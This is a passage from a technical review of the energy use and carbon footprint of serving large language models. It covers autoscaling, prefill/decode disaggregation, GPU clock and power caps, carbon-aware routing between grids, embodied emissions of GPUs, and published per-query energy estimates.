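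| Separate pools, adjusting only the clock speed | 81% |
| Separate pools, adjusting all three | 65% |

Using separate pools alone increased energy use, because each pool needs its own reserve. The savings from the three adjustments also overlap, since a server that the operator has switched off can't save more energy by running slowly. If each adjustment had saved the same proportion regardless of the others, all three together would have cut energy to 52% of the baseline instead of 65%.

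DynamoLLM's headline saving of 52% is the average for two simulated weeks of traffic, one from a conversation service (47%) and one from a coding service (56%). The baseline was a fixed cluster of 40 servers, large enough for the peak, while DynamoLLM used 24.6 on average. In tests at steady load, the saving was 57% at low load, 42% at medium load and only 15% at high load. An operator that already removes servers at night has therefore made part of this saving. The tests did not include the fairest comparison for such an operator, a single pool that changes only its number of servers.

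ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, resizes its services this way in production. *Taming the Chaos* (2025) describes HeteroScale, the system it uses to manage tens of thousands of GPUs. On a representative day, GPU utilization was 26.6 percentage points higher in the services that used HeteroScale than in services without automatic scaling. The system saves hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours a day. This doesn't translate directly into energy savings, because the remaining GPUs run at higher utilization and the released ones may go to other jobs.

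### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When prefill and decode share a GPU, a long prompt delays the next token for everyone in the batch. Operators can avoid this by running the two stages on separate machines, which is called *disaggregation*. One group of GPUs processes the prompts and sends each finished KV cache over the network to another group, which generates the answers. The operator can then choose the number of GPUs, the batch size and the clock speed separately for each stage.

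*DualScale* (Basit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits two earlier systems, Splitwise and DistServe, with showing that processing prompts and generating output on separate GPUs makes latency targets easier to meet without losing throughput. *DistServe* reports serving up to 7.4 times as many requests within the targets as systems that ran both stages on the same GPUs.

Disaggregation is now common in large services. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Aegaeon and ByteDance all use it. Operators can also get it in standard software such as vLLM and NVIDIA's Dynamo, which *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) describes as a layer that manages several common serving programs. Oviedo and colleagues (2025) still treated disaggregation as an improvement that providers were beginning to adopt, and left it out of their baseline.

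Sending the cache from one group of GPUs to the other adds a delay. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a 1,000-token prompt has a cache of 0.33 GB, which takes about 7 milliseconds to send at an assumed 50 GB a second. The 22 GB cache of a 68,000-token prompt takes almost half a second. The two groups also have to stay in balance, because a shortage of GPUs for one stage delays the whole service.

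Whether separation helps depends on the workload. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulates eight models on rented GPUs with a fixed hourly budget. Separate machines did better for all eight models when prompts were a hundredth as long as answers, and for seven when prompts were a hundred times as long. When prompts and answers were equally long, separation helped only four models, and in the worst case it cut performance by about 99%. These results compare performance for the same money and don't show how much energy each option would use.

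Basit and colleagues measured how much energy an operator can save after separating prefill and decode. Every five minutes, their system uses recent traffic to choose the number of replicas, the GPUs per replica and a baseline clock speed for each stage. It then adjusts the clocks before each step. For decode, it picks the slowest speed that should still deliver the next token on time. For prefill, it also considers the queue, because slowing one prompt delays all those behind it.

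The tests ran Llama 3.3 70B on sixteen H100s at 67% of the cluster's capacity. Compared with DistServe, which always runs its GPUs at full speed, the system used 28% to 39% less energy for prefill and 44% to 48% less for decode. Most of the saving came from the five-minute plans. Adjusting the clocks at each step saved a further 15% on average for prefill but only 6% for decode, where demand changes more smoothly. The tests covered each five-minute period separately, so the results leave out the energy of switching between plans.

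Other researchers split the work further, within each layer of the model. *Energy-Efficient LLM Serving via Disaggregated Attention--FFN and Flexible Frequency Scaling* (2026) proposes separate GPUs for attention and for the feed-forward network, the other main part of a layer, because different clock speeds suit the two parts. It reports substantial energy savings. In the simulations for *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, however, this split never outperformed ordinary shared GPUs on the same budget.

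### Letting many models share GPUs

Alibaba's Aegaeon cut the number of GPUs for a group of models from 1,192 to 213 by letting several models take turns on each GPU. Earlier systems switched between models only when an answer was finished. Since nearly half of the rarely used models are processing a request at any moment, those systems could fit fewer than three models per GPU.

Aegaeon can pause an answer partway through, move the answer's KV cache to ordinary memory, load another model and return to the first one later. This switch can take tens of seconds, but Xiang and colleagues cut it to under a second by keeping the serving program running instead of restarting it, and often loading the next model's weights in advance. In tests, ten decode GPUs served up to 70 models.

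A model that generates tokens faster than its latency target requires can pause without users noticing. For example, if it generates a token every 20 milliseconds and the target is 100, one second of work produces 50 tokens. The service can show these to the user over five seconds, which leaves the GPU four seconds for other models. With a target of 20 milliseconds, there would be no time to spare. In the strictest test, with limits of 2 seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, Aegaeon did no better than a system that keeps two models in memory permanently.

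The 82% reduction in GPUs also depends on a baseline with a lot of spare capacity. The 213 GPUs serve 28 small models that need one GPU each and 19 larger ones that need four each. One replica of every model would take 104 GPUs, so the original 1,192 were enough for more than eleven replicas of each. Part of the reduction therefore probably came from trimming this spare capacity, which is safer when any GPU can serve any model.

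Xiang and colleagues counted GPUs but did not measure energy. Vadari measured 122 watts for an idle H100 with a program loaded. If each of the 979 freed GPUs would otherwise have idled at that power, switching them all off would save about 120 kW, or 1 GWh a year, but Alibaba probably had other uses for them. Alibaba Cloud (2025) reports that the technology is running in its Model Studio service, where calls to models grew fifteenfold in a year.

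### Lower clocks and power caps

Operators can save energy by lowering a GPU's clock speed, which determines how many operations it can perform each second. At a lower clock speed, the chip can run at a lower voltage, so its power often falls by more than its speed. Decode slows relatively little because the GPU spends much of each step waiting for memory. Operators can either fix the clock at a lower speed or set a *power cap*, which slows the GPU only when it would otherwise draw more than a set number of watts.

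In *AdaptShift*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a decode step for eight requests with Qwen3-14B on an NVIDIA H20. Lowering the GPU's clock from 1,590 to 1,140 MHz cut the step's energy by 19%, from 5.80 to 4.69 joules, but lengthened the step from 14 to 17 milliseconds.

A controller that always picks the slowest permissible clock speed can waste energy, because each step takes longer and the GPU draws static power throughout. In one set of tests, the most energy-efficient clock speed rose from 690 MHz at three requests a second to about 1,140 MHz at eight.

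Changing a GPU's clock speed also takes time. The median delay was 9 to 23 milliseconds, depending on the GPU, and some changes took more than 100. If the load shifts again after a single step, the 19% saving shrinks to 7%. Cui and colleagues' system therefore raises the clock speed immediately when a latency target is at risk, but lowers it only if the slower speed is likely to last long enough to save energy. In one test, this check cut the share of requests that missed the per-token target from 29% to under 2%.

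Overall, the system used 20% to 40% less GPU energy than NVIDIA's default settings on dense models. Two further tests show how much of the saving a fixed lower clock can achieve:

| Test | Saving with a fixed lower clock | Saving with AdaptShift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B on six H20s, with separate prefill and decode | 21% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, on four GB200s | 17% | 26% |

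Choosing one sensible clock speed thus gives an operator more than half of the benefit in these tests, without any new control software. The gains were also larger at lower load. When Cui and colleagues replayed the traffic at a quarter of its original rate, the system produced 73% more tokens per joule than the default, or 42% less energy per token. At one and a half times the original rate, it produced only 14% more tokens per joule, or about 12% less energy per token, and 5.3% of requests missed the per-token latency target.

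These percentages cover only the GPUs. On a full server, slower steps mean fewer answers per hour, so each answer accounts for more of the energy used by processors, memory and fans. The earlier figures for an idle H100 server imply that these parts draw about 200 watts per GPU. Adding that to the H20 example would reduce the saving from 19% to about 6%. A half-empty server stays on for the same time either way, so the operator keeps the full saving in joules, though it is a smaller percentage of the total.

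Power caps have a different use in a new data centre, because lower power per GPU leaves room for more GPUs. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, explain how Meta planned a 150 MW site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. They estimated the effect of different caps on the site's total output, assuming it fills the freed power with more GPUs:

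| Cap per GPU | Output per GPU | Output of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W (maximum) | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

Meta planned for 960 watts, and raised the cap to 1,020 after measuring how much power the racks really drew.

These estimates are for training, and decode might lose even less speed, because the GPU's memory runs as fast at 1,000 watts as at 1,200. At 800 watts, though, memory speed falls by 15%, so the cap can't go much lower without delaying users' text. Earlier simulations in Microsoft's *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* suggested that operators who manage power this way could fit 30% more servers into existing clusters that serve models. In both cases, the operator gets more output from the same electricity supply, but the site as a whole doesn't use less electricity.

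### Sending easy requests to smaller models

A provider can also use a *router*, a small program that judges how hard each request is and sends the easy ones to a smaller model. The possible saving depends on how much less energy the smaller model uses. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.09 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B. Stojkovic and colleagues measured a similar gap, with Llama 2 70B using four times as much energy as Llama 2 13B for the same type of request.

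Some answers from the smaller model will be too poor, and the larger model then has to start again. The average energy per request is therefore

> router + small-model energy × share sent to it + large-model energy × (share sent straight to it + share retried)

If the provider sends half its requests to the 70-billion-parameter model and the larger model has to redo a tenth of those, the average request uses 0.26 Wh, a third less than if the larger model handled everything. This estimate uses Oviedo and colleagues' figures and assumes the router uses almost no energy. Trying the smaller model first would save energy even if half its answers failed, but users would wait longer and see more bad answers, so quality would limit routing well before energy did.

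This calculation assumes that both models stay busy. A service with little traffic might save nothing, because it would split that traffic between two half-empty batches and keep two sets of weights in memory. A small model that gives longer answers can also use up part of the saving. In their 2025 benchmark, Chung and colleagues found that one model's answers were on average 36% longer than another's.

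Routing suits single questions better than long agent sessions. If the model changes partway through a session, the new model cannot reuse the cached prompt. In the earlier example of a 68,000-token prompt, losing the cache raised prefill energy almost tenfold. A router for agents should therefore choose a model at the start of a session, or switch only when many calls are still to come.

### Filling quiet hours with work that can wait

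A cluster sized for the busiest hour has a lot of unused capacity. In the traffic that Stojkovic and colleagues studied, peak load was 1.7 times the average for the conversation service and 2.8 times the average for the coding service. Fixed clusters just large enough for those peaks would run at 59% and 36% of capacity on average. Operators can use the spare capacity for jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as summarizing an archive, testing a new model or generating training data.

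In the server power figures used earlier, an idle server draws 2.7 kW and a full one 11.3 kW, so filling an idle server with work adds 8.6 kW. Running the same work on a separate server would add 11.3 kW. Using the idle server therefore saves roughly a quarter of the energy, and the operator doesn't have to buy a second one.

Deferrable requests can also fill gaps in a batch that is already running. The GPUs read the model's weights once per step for the whole batch, so adding these requests takes little extra energy. But they take up cache memory and lengthen each step slightly, so the software has to be able to pause them as soon as more users' requests arrive.

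DeepSeek already moves servers to research and training at night. *ROSE* (2026) proposes combining serving and training more closely, with GPUs that serve users also running rollouts, the practice attempts a model learns from during reinforcement learning. Operators can also run deferrable work when electricity is cleaner, which lowers the emissions per unit of energy but not the amount of energy used.

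The possible savings depend on what the operator already does with its idle machines. If it switches them off or gives them to another team, it has few idle hours left to fill with deferrable work. Deferrable work and automatic resizing both rely on the same idle time, so an operator can't add their savings together.

### Why efficiency often pays

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. Stojkovic and colleagues calculated that their system would save a customer $1,363 an hour in GPU rental but only $4.40 an hour in electricity. Operators therefore have little financial reason to change their service just to save electricity, but they have a strong reason to use fewer GPUs, and most ways of doing that also save energy.

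Scarce power gives it another reason. Ardestani and colleagues write that electricity supply has overtaken the supply of AI chips as the main limit on growth, and that unused power costs a company more in lost computing than it saves on the bill. At a site with a fixed supply,

> tokens per second = power available ÷ energy per token

A company that cuts energy per token by a fifth can produce 25% more tokens from the same grid connection, and sell them if it has enough customers. Larger batches, newer GPUs and well-chosen power caps all raise revenue in this way. They also reduce the carbon footprint of each answer, but the site may use as much electricity as before.

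### Where cost and energy part

Running GPUs at lower clock speeds can save energy but requires more GPUs. In one of Basit and colleagues' tests, DistServe handled the traffic with 14 GPUs at 1.83 GHz, while the lower-energy plan needed 16 GPUs at 1.08 to 1.35 GHz. Even if the 14 GPUs had drawn their full 700 watts each and the slower plan had halved the total, it would save about 5 kW, or $0.50 an hour at an assumed electricity price of $0.10 per kWh. Renting two more H100s at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost $4 an hour. An operator would therefore choose the slower plan if it already owned idle GPUs, but not if it had to rent them. The two extra GPUs also add embodied emissions.

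Operators keep spare capacity running so that their services stay fast, even though it uses energy and costs money. ByteDance's engineers keep more replicas running in quiet hours than the load requires, in case traffic surges. A company could easily lose more money from customers leaving after a slow morning than it saved on electricity overnight.

Saving energy and cutting latency conflict most when a provider sells extra speed. Suppose it runs the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s with a batch of only 16 requests. Reading the weights and caches takes 2.8 milliseconds, and communication between the GPUs adds the 3.2 milliseconds assumed earlier, so each user gets a token every 6 milliseconds, four times as fast as on two H100s with a full batch of 275. By the same rough method as before, each token takes nearly six times as much energy (about 0.8 joules instead of 0.14) and about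 17 times as much GPU time. If customers will pay enough for the speed to cover the cost of that GPU time, the version that uses the most energy per token can also be the most profitable.

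## How does energy become carbon, and do place, time and hardware age matter?

A provider's operational emissions are its energy use multiplied by the carbon intensity of its electricity. Carbon intensity varies so much between grids that generating the same answer can emit twenty times as much carbon in one country as in another. It also changes from hour to hour, but a provider can't delay an answer until the power is cleaner when someone is waiting for it. Hardware age matters mostly when a company decides what to buy.

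### One query under different accounting methods

A grid's *average* carbon intensity is the mean of its power sources' intensities, weighted by their shares of generation. *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026) gives medians of 490 g/kWh for gas and 820 for coal, and less than 50 for nuclear and solar. A grid that gets half its power from gas at 490 g/kWh and half from nuclear at 40 would average 265 g/kWh.

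The *marginal* intensity counts only the power plants that change their output when demand changes. If the nuclear plants on this grid already run at full output, gas plants supply any extra demand, and the marginal intensity is 490 g/kWh. It can also fall to zero. Around midday, California's solar farms often produce more than the grid can use, so operators switch some of them off (*curtailment*). A data centre that draws more power at that moment uses electricity that would otherwise have been wasted.

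The table prices the 300-token answer from the first worked example, which takes 0.195 Wh including building overhead:

| Method | Carbon intensity | Emissions of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grid average, California | 261 g/kWh | 0.051 g |
| Marginal, northern California, mean over a year | 332 g/kWh | 0.065 g |
| Marginal, northern California, during curtailment | 0 g/kWh | 0 g |
| Location-based, Google in 2024 | 345 g/kWh | 0.067 g |
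| Market-based, Google in 2024 | 94 g/kWh | 0.018 g |
| Gas generator on site | 490 g/kWh | 0.096 g |

The California average comes from *EcoServe* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a design for lower-carbon AI servers. The marginal figures come from *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (Bernhard and Yardimci, 2026), which used a year of data from the provider WattTime. In that data, between 73% and 91% of northern California's midday readings were zero.

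Some data centres burn gas on site because they can't get enough power from the grid. A small turbine that wastes its heat would emit more than the median in the table. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies follow, emissions from this gas count as the company's direct emissions. The clean-power purchases behind the market-based method apply only to electricity a company buys, so it can't use them to reduce the emissions it reports from burning gas. A company that reports 94 g/kWh for grid electricity would report five times as much for the same answer if it switched to on-site gas.

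The effect on the atmosphere may be much smaller. Bernhard and Yardimci give marginal emissions readings from July of about 568 g/kWh for Dallas and 603 g/kWh for Atlanta. At such moments, an efficient on-site gas generator could emit less than the grid would to supply the same load.

Average figures are useful for dividing up past emissions because the shares add up to the total. Bernhard and Yardimci argue for marginal figures when a decision moves demand from one grid to another, citing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Electricity Maps' *Optimizing electricity consumption with a marginal signal may not reduce its carbon footprint* disagrees, partly because companies have to report their footprints with average figures. Both sides have a commercial interest. Bernhard and Yardimci work for Solyx AI, which develops the router they tested, and Electricity Maps sells grid data.

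Marginal figures suit decisions about the next few minutes better than decisions about where to build. They are based on the power plants that exist today, while a data centre that runs for fifteen years also influences which plants get built.

### Least energy usually means least carbon

Shi and colleagues built a framework, PRISM, on the distinction described earlier between the computing set-up, which they call the *configuration*, and the place and time in which it runs. They derive three propositions from it:

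1. At a fixed place and time, the configuration that uses the least energy also has the lowest operational carbon.
2. For a given workload, every configuration gives the same ranking of places and times by operational carbon.
3. Embodied emissions can reverse the ranking of configurations if the one that uses more energy has a small enough share of the emissions from making hardware.

At a given place and time, the operator multiplies every configuration's energy by the same PUE and carbon intensity, so the configurations rank the same by operational emissions as by energy. *RequestRouter* (2026) reports a measured case in which one way of running a model used 0.48 times as much energy per token as another. It also caused 0.48 times the operational emissions, whether the electricity's carbon intensity was 50, 200 or 500 g/kWh.

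For the third proposition, suppose configuration A uses less energy than configuration B. B still has the smaller total footprint if

> embodied share of A − embodied share of B > PUE × carbon intensity × (energy of B − energy of A)

The right-hand side shrinks as electricity gets cleaner, so reversals are most likely on the cleanest grids. In one Norwegian example, Qwen3-30B on two H100s used 16.9% more energy per code completion than Qwen3-4B on one, but caused less carbon in total. The larger model handled requests faster, so each request accounted for less of the hardware's embodied carbon. This saving was 1.83 times the extra operational carbon, so the reversal would disappear on a grid with twice Norway's carbon intensity.

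Such reversals changed the best choice in only 4 of 882 settings, so an operator that has already chosen its region will almost always minimize carbon by minimizing energy.

Energy use is a poor guide to choosing a region. The same configuration uses nearly the same energy everywhere, and only the PUE differs, so an efficient building on a high-carbon grid can have the lowest energy use. Of six cities that Shi and colleagues compared, Melbourne had the lowest energy use and Los Angeles the lowest carbon emissions. Choosing Melbourne would raise emissions by 194% above the minimum, while choosing Los Angeles would raise energy use by at most 8.4%. The 194% depends on which cities they compared, but emissions are likely to differ more than energy use in other comparisons too, because carbon intensity varies far more than PUE.

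The second proposition is less reliable in practice because it assumes that a request uses the same energy in every region. Small batches use much more energy per token, so a nearly empty server on a clean grid can emit more carbon than a full server on a dirty one.

### Sending requests to cleaner grids

*Context Is Not Free* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average carbon intensity of national electricity in 2024 ranged from 35 g/kWh in Switzerland to 705 g/kWh in India. The 0.195 Wh answer would emit 0.007 g in Switzerland and 0.14 g in India. The study also tracked Austria, Belgium, Great Britain and California at five-minute intervals through 2025. At any moment, carbon intensity typically differed 2.25-fold between these regions, and each was the cleanest between 13% and 32% of the time.

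Topcu and colleagues simulated how much a provider could save by exploiting such gaps. They modelled 512 A100s in sixteen data centres on several continents, running three fairly small models. Each request had to get its first token within 3 seconds and later tokens within an average of 100 or 200 milliseconds each, depending on the model. Their best scheduler collected requests for a tenth of a second and assigned them together, with a limit on how many each data centre could take.

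It cut operational emissions by 54% to 60% at low load, compared with sending requests to each data centre in turn. At high load, the largest savings by any scheduler in the main test were 32% to 38%, because the clean data centres filled up. Queues were a bigger problem than distance. A round trip between regions took 85 to 280 milliseconds, but a scheduler that prioritised low emissions and ignored capacity missed the latency targets for up to 55% of requests.

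Schedulers also need up-to-date information about load. When they got updates only every five seconds, they kept sending requests to data centres that were already full, and 10.5% to 32% of requests missed their targets.

Moving requests away from a dirty grid leaves machines there switched on but mostly idle. In the simulation, idle machines and the computers around the GPUs caused 28% to 81% of the remaining emissions, mostly on grids with above-median carbon intensity. A provider could cut emissions further by switching some of those machines off, but would then have less capacity ready for bursts of requests.

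Bernhard and Yardimci tested a simpler router on real hardware, with one A100 in Arizona and one in Virginia, for about 48 hours. The strongest carbon setting raised Arizona's share of the traffic from 56% to 63%. Emissions were 1.45% lower than with the company's ordinary load balancer, but the 95th-percentile response time rose 11.7%, from 18.7 to 20.9 seconds. The test deliberately overloaded the GPUs, and all the routing settings shared them, so it is weak evidence about the size of either effect.

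They then simulated a year of traffic across 19 US grid regions. A gentle policy cut emissions by 23%, and an aggressive one cut them by 34% to 51%, depending on how much credit they gave curtailed power. These figures are upper limits because the simulated router used the true marginal intensity instead of a forecast, energy per token stayed constant, and one region could take half of all traffic.

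The aggressive policy saved 54% before accounting for conversations that had to stay where they started. Most of that, 32 percentage points, came from a fixed preference for regions with low annual averages, and the other 22 came from hourly adjustments to follow the grid.

A router also needs a signal that can be compared between regions. WattTime offers an index that ranks a region's current carbon intensity against that region's own range. Atlanta at 603 g/kWh scored better than Dallas at 568 because Dallas is often much cleaner than that and Atlanta rarely is. The first version of Bernhard and Yardimci's router used this index and could send work to the dirtier grid, so they switched to the absolute figures.

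Laws and contracts can rule out the cleanest region. Topcu and colleagues mention the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe, but their simulated requests could go anywhere. A provider that must keep European prompts in Europe can still choose among European grids, but it has less room to cut emissions than the simulation suggests.

### Why long conversations should often stay put

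A conversation's KV cache exists only where the model handled the earlier turns. A new region has to process the whole history again, so moving saves carbon on the next turn only if

> carbon intensity of new region ÷ carbon intensity of old region < energy with the cache ÷ energy without it

Zhang and colleagues calculate that moving a query with 4,000 tokens of history to another region reduces emissions only if the new region's grid is at least 68% cleaner. If the original grid emits 400 g/kWh, the new one must emit less than 128 g/kWh. In a sample of real chats, 40% of queries had at least 4,000 tokens of history. For queries with more than 8,000 tokens, losing the cache raised emissions by a median of 632%.

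Coding agents are even harder to move. The earlier estimate for a typical Copilot call was 1,700 joules with caching and 9,400 without, so the new region's electricity would have to be about 82% cleaner for a single call to break even on carbon. If the session stays there, the model rebuilds the cache only once, and the threshold falls to about 39% over seven calls of that size. After a long pause, the provider may have deleted the cache anyway, in which case moving requires no extra prefill.

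Zhang and colleagues built a router that takes the cache into account when it chooses a model, GPU and region. In simulations with real conversations, it emitted 16.1% less than a carbon-aware router that ignored the cache, and 23.1% less in sessions of more than 30 turns. In one dataset, both routers sent about 57% of queries to the cleanest region, but the new router made the models recompute only 9.4% of the history, compared with 27.7% for the other.

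The simulations by Topcu and colleagues and by Bernhard and Yardimci leave out cache rebuilding, so their estimated savings are a better guide for single questions than for agents.

### Waiting for a cleaner hour

Providers can delay jobs that nobody is waiting for, which typically have a deadline of 24 hours. Li and colleagues found that such jobs took up an average of 21% of capacity in one service at a large cloud company and 45% in another. If the provider could run them on electricity with half the usual carbon intensity, operational emissions would fall by roughly a tenth in the first service and just over a fifth in the second. This assumes that these jobs' share of energy matches their share of capacity.

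On a grid with a lot of solar power, electricity is cleanest around midday, when many services are also busy. An operator that delays jobs until then may need extra machines, whereas at night it could run them on machines it already has. A provider can also respond to changes in carbon intensity without delaying requests, as GreenCache does by resizing prompt caches.

### What making an accelerator emits

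Published estimates of the emissions from making one GPU differ more than tenfold, partly because the chips differ and partly because the estimates include different components. *GreenLLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts only the processor and its memory. The EcoServe model also includes circuit boards, cooling and power supply.

NVIDIA's figures cover emissions from producing an eight-GPU board, from raw materials to the factory gate. NVIDIA (2025) states that the figures follow an international standard and that a third party verified them. Introl's *Carbon Accounting for AI Workloads* (2025) gives NVIDIA's total for the H100 board as 1,312 kg of CO2 equivalent. For the B200 board, the parts that NVIDIA lists add up to 2,142 kg, or 94% of the total, which implies a total of about 2,280 kg. Memory accounts for almost half.

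| Estimate | GPU | Embodied emissions per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GreenLLM | A100 | 26 kg |
| EcoServe | Typical GPU | 120 kg |
| NVIDIA | H100 | 164 kg |
| NVIDIA | B200 | About 285 kg |

Making a B200 causes more emissions than making an H100, but the B200 also does more work. NVIDIA puts its embodied emissions at 0.50 g per exaflop (a billion billion operations), down from 0.66 g for the H100. The calculation assumes that the chips run for their whole working life.

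If an H100 board stays busy for five years, the 0.08 seconds of node time for one answer in the worked example accounts for about 0.0007 g of embodied emissions. That is 1% of the operational emissions at 380 g/kWh, but nearly a fifth of those at 20 g/kWh, a typical figure for Sweden. A full account would also include the rest of the server, the building and idle time.

The accounting method also affects how important manufacturing looks. Li and colleagues note that embodied emissions make up more than half of the total for large cloud companies when they use renewable energy. Market-based accounting can give this result even where the local grid still relies heavily on gas and coal.

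### Should old hardware stay in service?

GreenLLM pairs older GPUs with a new one. In one arrangement, an A100 does the prefill and an older T4 or V100 does the decode. In another, the old GPU runs a small model that drafts several tokens, and the A100 runs the large model, which checks them all at once (*speculative decoding*). In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, GreenLLM cut carbon by up to 40.6% compared with ordinary serving on an A100 alone, while 90% of requests met their latency targets.

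GreenLLM presents reusing old GPUs as a way to reduce embodied emissions. At low request rates, however, adding the old GPUs raised embodied emissions, and the savings came from using less energy. A T4 draws at most 70 watts, compared with 400 for the A100, so it suits small jobs. At higher rates, GreenLLM stopped using the old GPUs and ran both models on the A100. Part of the overall saving therefore came from speculative decoding, which the comparison system didn't use.

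EcoServe is also a mixed case. It cuts carbon by up to 47% with four measures:

- It runs some offline decoding on the servers' idle CPUs.
- It matches the type of GPU to each job.
- It buys servers with less memory and storage.
- It keeps the rest of the server for nine years but replaces the GPUs every three.

The last measure keeps servers longer but replaces GPUs sooner than the four-year cycle Li and colleagues used for comparison. They assume embodied emissions of 800 kg for the server without its GPU and 120 kg for the GPU. Per year of use, the server's embodied emissions fall from 200 to 89 kg, while the GPU's rise from 30 to 40 kg. Li and colleagues also assume that GPU efficiency doubles every 3.5 years, so replacing GPUs sooner saves electricity. Together, these changes cut total emissions by about 16% over ten years.

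In *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, Bashir, Gohil and colleagues (2024) object to using embodied emissions to decide where a job runs. Suppose a company in Sweden owns an old server that needs 0.3 kWh for a job and a new one that needs 0.2 kWh. At 20 g/kWh, the job causes 6 g of operational emissions on the old server and 4 g on the new one. If the company adds embodied shares of 10 g for the old server and 20 g for the new one, the old server appears better, at 16 g against 24 g. But the company has already bought both servers, so their embodied emissions are the same whichever one it uses, and running the job on the old one adds 2 g to its total emissions.

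The mistake does the most harm in partly full data centres that mix old and new servers. If every server is busy, the scheduler can't choose between them. Shi and Ding worked on both GreenLLM and PRISM. The PRISM paper cites this argument, and PRISM leaves embodied emissions out of its routing decisions.

The sunk-carbon argument is right for scheduling on machines a company already owns. GreenLLM's low-load arrangements can still make sense there because they save energy. Embodied emissions belong in buying decisions, such as how long to keep servers, how much memory to order, or whether to buy used GPUs. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on V100s that cost $60 each. It reports the GPUs' footprint both with embodied emissions spread over a longer life and with none counted. Counting none is reasonable if the GPUs would otherwise have been scrapped.

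EcoServe's use of idle CPUs affects both decisions. Li and colleagues estimate that it reduces the GPU capacity needed for offline work at peak times by a factor of 1.32, but this avoids embodied emissions only if the company then buys fewer GPUs. That is plausible in a fast-growing fleet, where freed capacity can reduce the next order. In a fixed fleet, the only effect may be that the CPUs use more electricity than the GPUs would have.

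Whether to replace a working GPU depends on how quickly the energy savings make up for the emissions from making the new one. Suppose a B200 draws 700 watts on average and uses 35% less energy than the H100s that would otherwise do its work, the median saving in the earlier comparison. It then saves about 380 watts. With electricity at 380 g/kWh, the savings make up for the 285 kg emitted in making the B200 in under three months, so keeping the old GPUs running would cause more emissions than replacing them. At 20 g/kWh, this takes more than four years, and including the emissions from making a new server to house the GPU could push the break-even point beyond the GPU's working life.

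## How much does one query emit, and why do published figures disagree?

An ordinary chat question to a large, busy service uses roughly 0.2 to 0.4 Wh. Generating that electricity emits between about 0.02 and 0.15 g of CO2 equivalent, depending mostly on whether the provider takes credit for the clean power it buys. Long reasoning tasks and agent sessions use ten to a hundred times as much electricity. In a comparison by Oviedo and colleagues, published figures for one query range from 0.04 Wh to about 21 Wh. They differ because researchers and companies count different equipment, run the machines at different loads and define a query differently.

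### The main figures

For years, the usual figure was about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query. Alex de Vries calculated it in 2023 from the specifications of A100 GPUs and an assumed 175 billion parameters for the model. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o on H100s, with an answer of 500 tokens. It assumed that a query takes one second of one GPU's time, and that the GPU and everything around it draw 70% of a 1,500-watt maximum:

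> 1 second × 1,500 watts × 0.7 = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh

One second of GPU time is a reasonable guess, since Llama 3.1 405B would need about 1.1 seconds for 500 tokens at the speed in the first worked example.

Three providers published figures in the summer of 2025. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours", in a blog post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Altman did not give a method. In July, the French company Mistral AI reported 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat. Google's paper came out in August. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025) concluded that the three companies' numbers cannot be compared, because their methods differ and are partly unclear.

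Outside researchers have added estimates and measurements. Oviedo and colleagues cite one by Jegham and colleagues (2025), based on how fast GPT-4o returns text to customers.

| Source | Workload | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | GPT-4o, 500-token answer | GPU with its share of server and building, calculated | 0.3 Wh |
| Altman, June 2025 | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated | 0.34 Wh |
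| Mistral AI, July 2025 | 400-token answer | Life-cycle analysis, without users' devices | 1.14 g |
| Elsworth and colleagues, May 2025 | Median Gemini text prompt, length not stated | AI servers, idle machines and building, measured | 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g (market-based) |
| Jegham and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, 300-token answer | Estimated from response speed | 0.42 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | Models over 200 billion parameters, median answer of 300 tokens | Busy server and building, simulated | 0.31 Wh |
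| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | The same, median answer of 5,000 tokens | The same | 3.91 Wh |
| Chung and colleagues, 2026 | Open models, conversation, average of 717 tokens | GPUs only, measured in the lowest-energy set-up | 0.05 Wh |
| Chung and colleagues, 2026 | Open models, problem solving, average of 6,988 tokens | The same | 1.3 Wh |

Five of the chat figures lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, but they confirm each other less than their closeness suggests. Neither Altman nor Google states how long the answers were, so their figures could cover quite different amounts of work. The middle half of Oviedo and colleagues' simulated queries ranges from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh, which is wide enough to include nearly any plausible figure. Their estimate also leaves out idle machines, which Google counts. Applying the fleet factor of 1.31 from the discussion of spare capacity raises it from 0.31 to 0.41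 Wh. The figures agree on the order of magnitude, but I would not read anything into the second digit.

Mistral's figure is the outlier, at about 35 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from carbon accounting. At the location-based intensity of 345 g/kWh, Google's 0.24 Wh produces 0.083 g, and adding 0.010 g for hardware and direct emissions brings the total to 0.093 g, still only a twelfth of Mistral's figure. The difference in dates may explain much of the rest. Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions for the median prompt fell 44-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, so by Google's own method the figure a year earlier was about 1.4 g, more than Mistral's.

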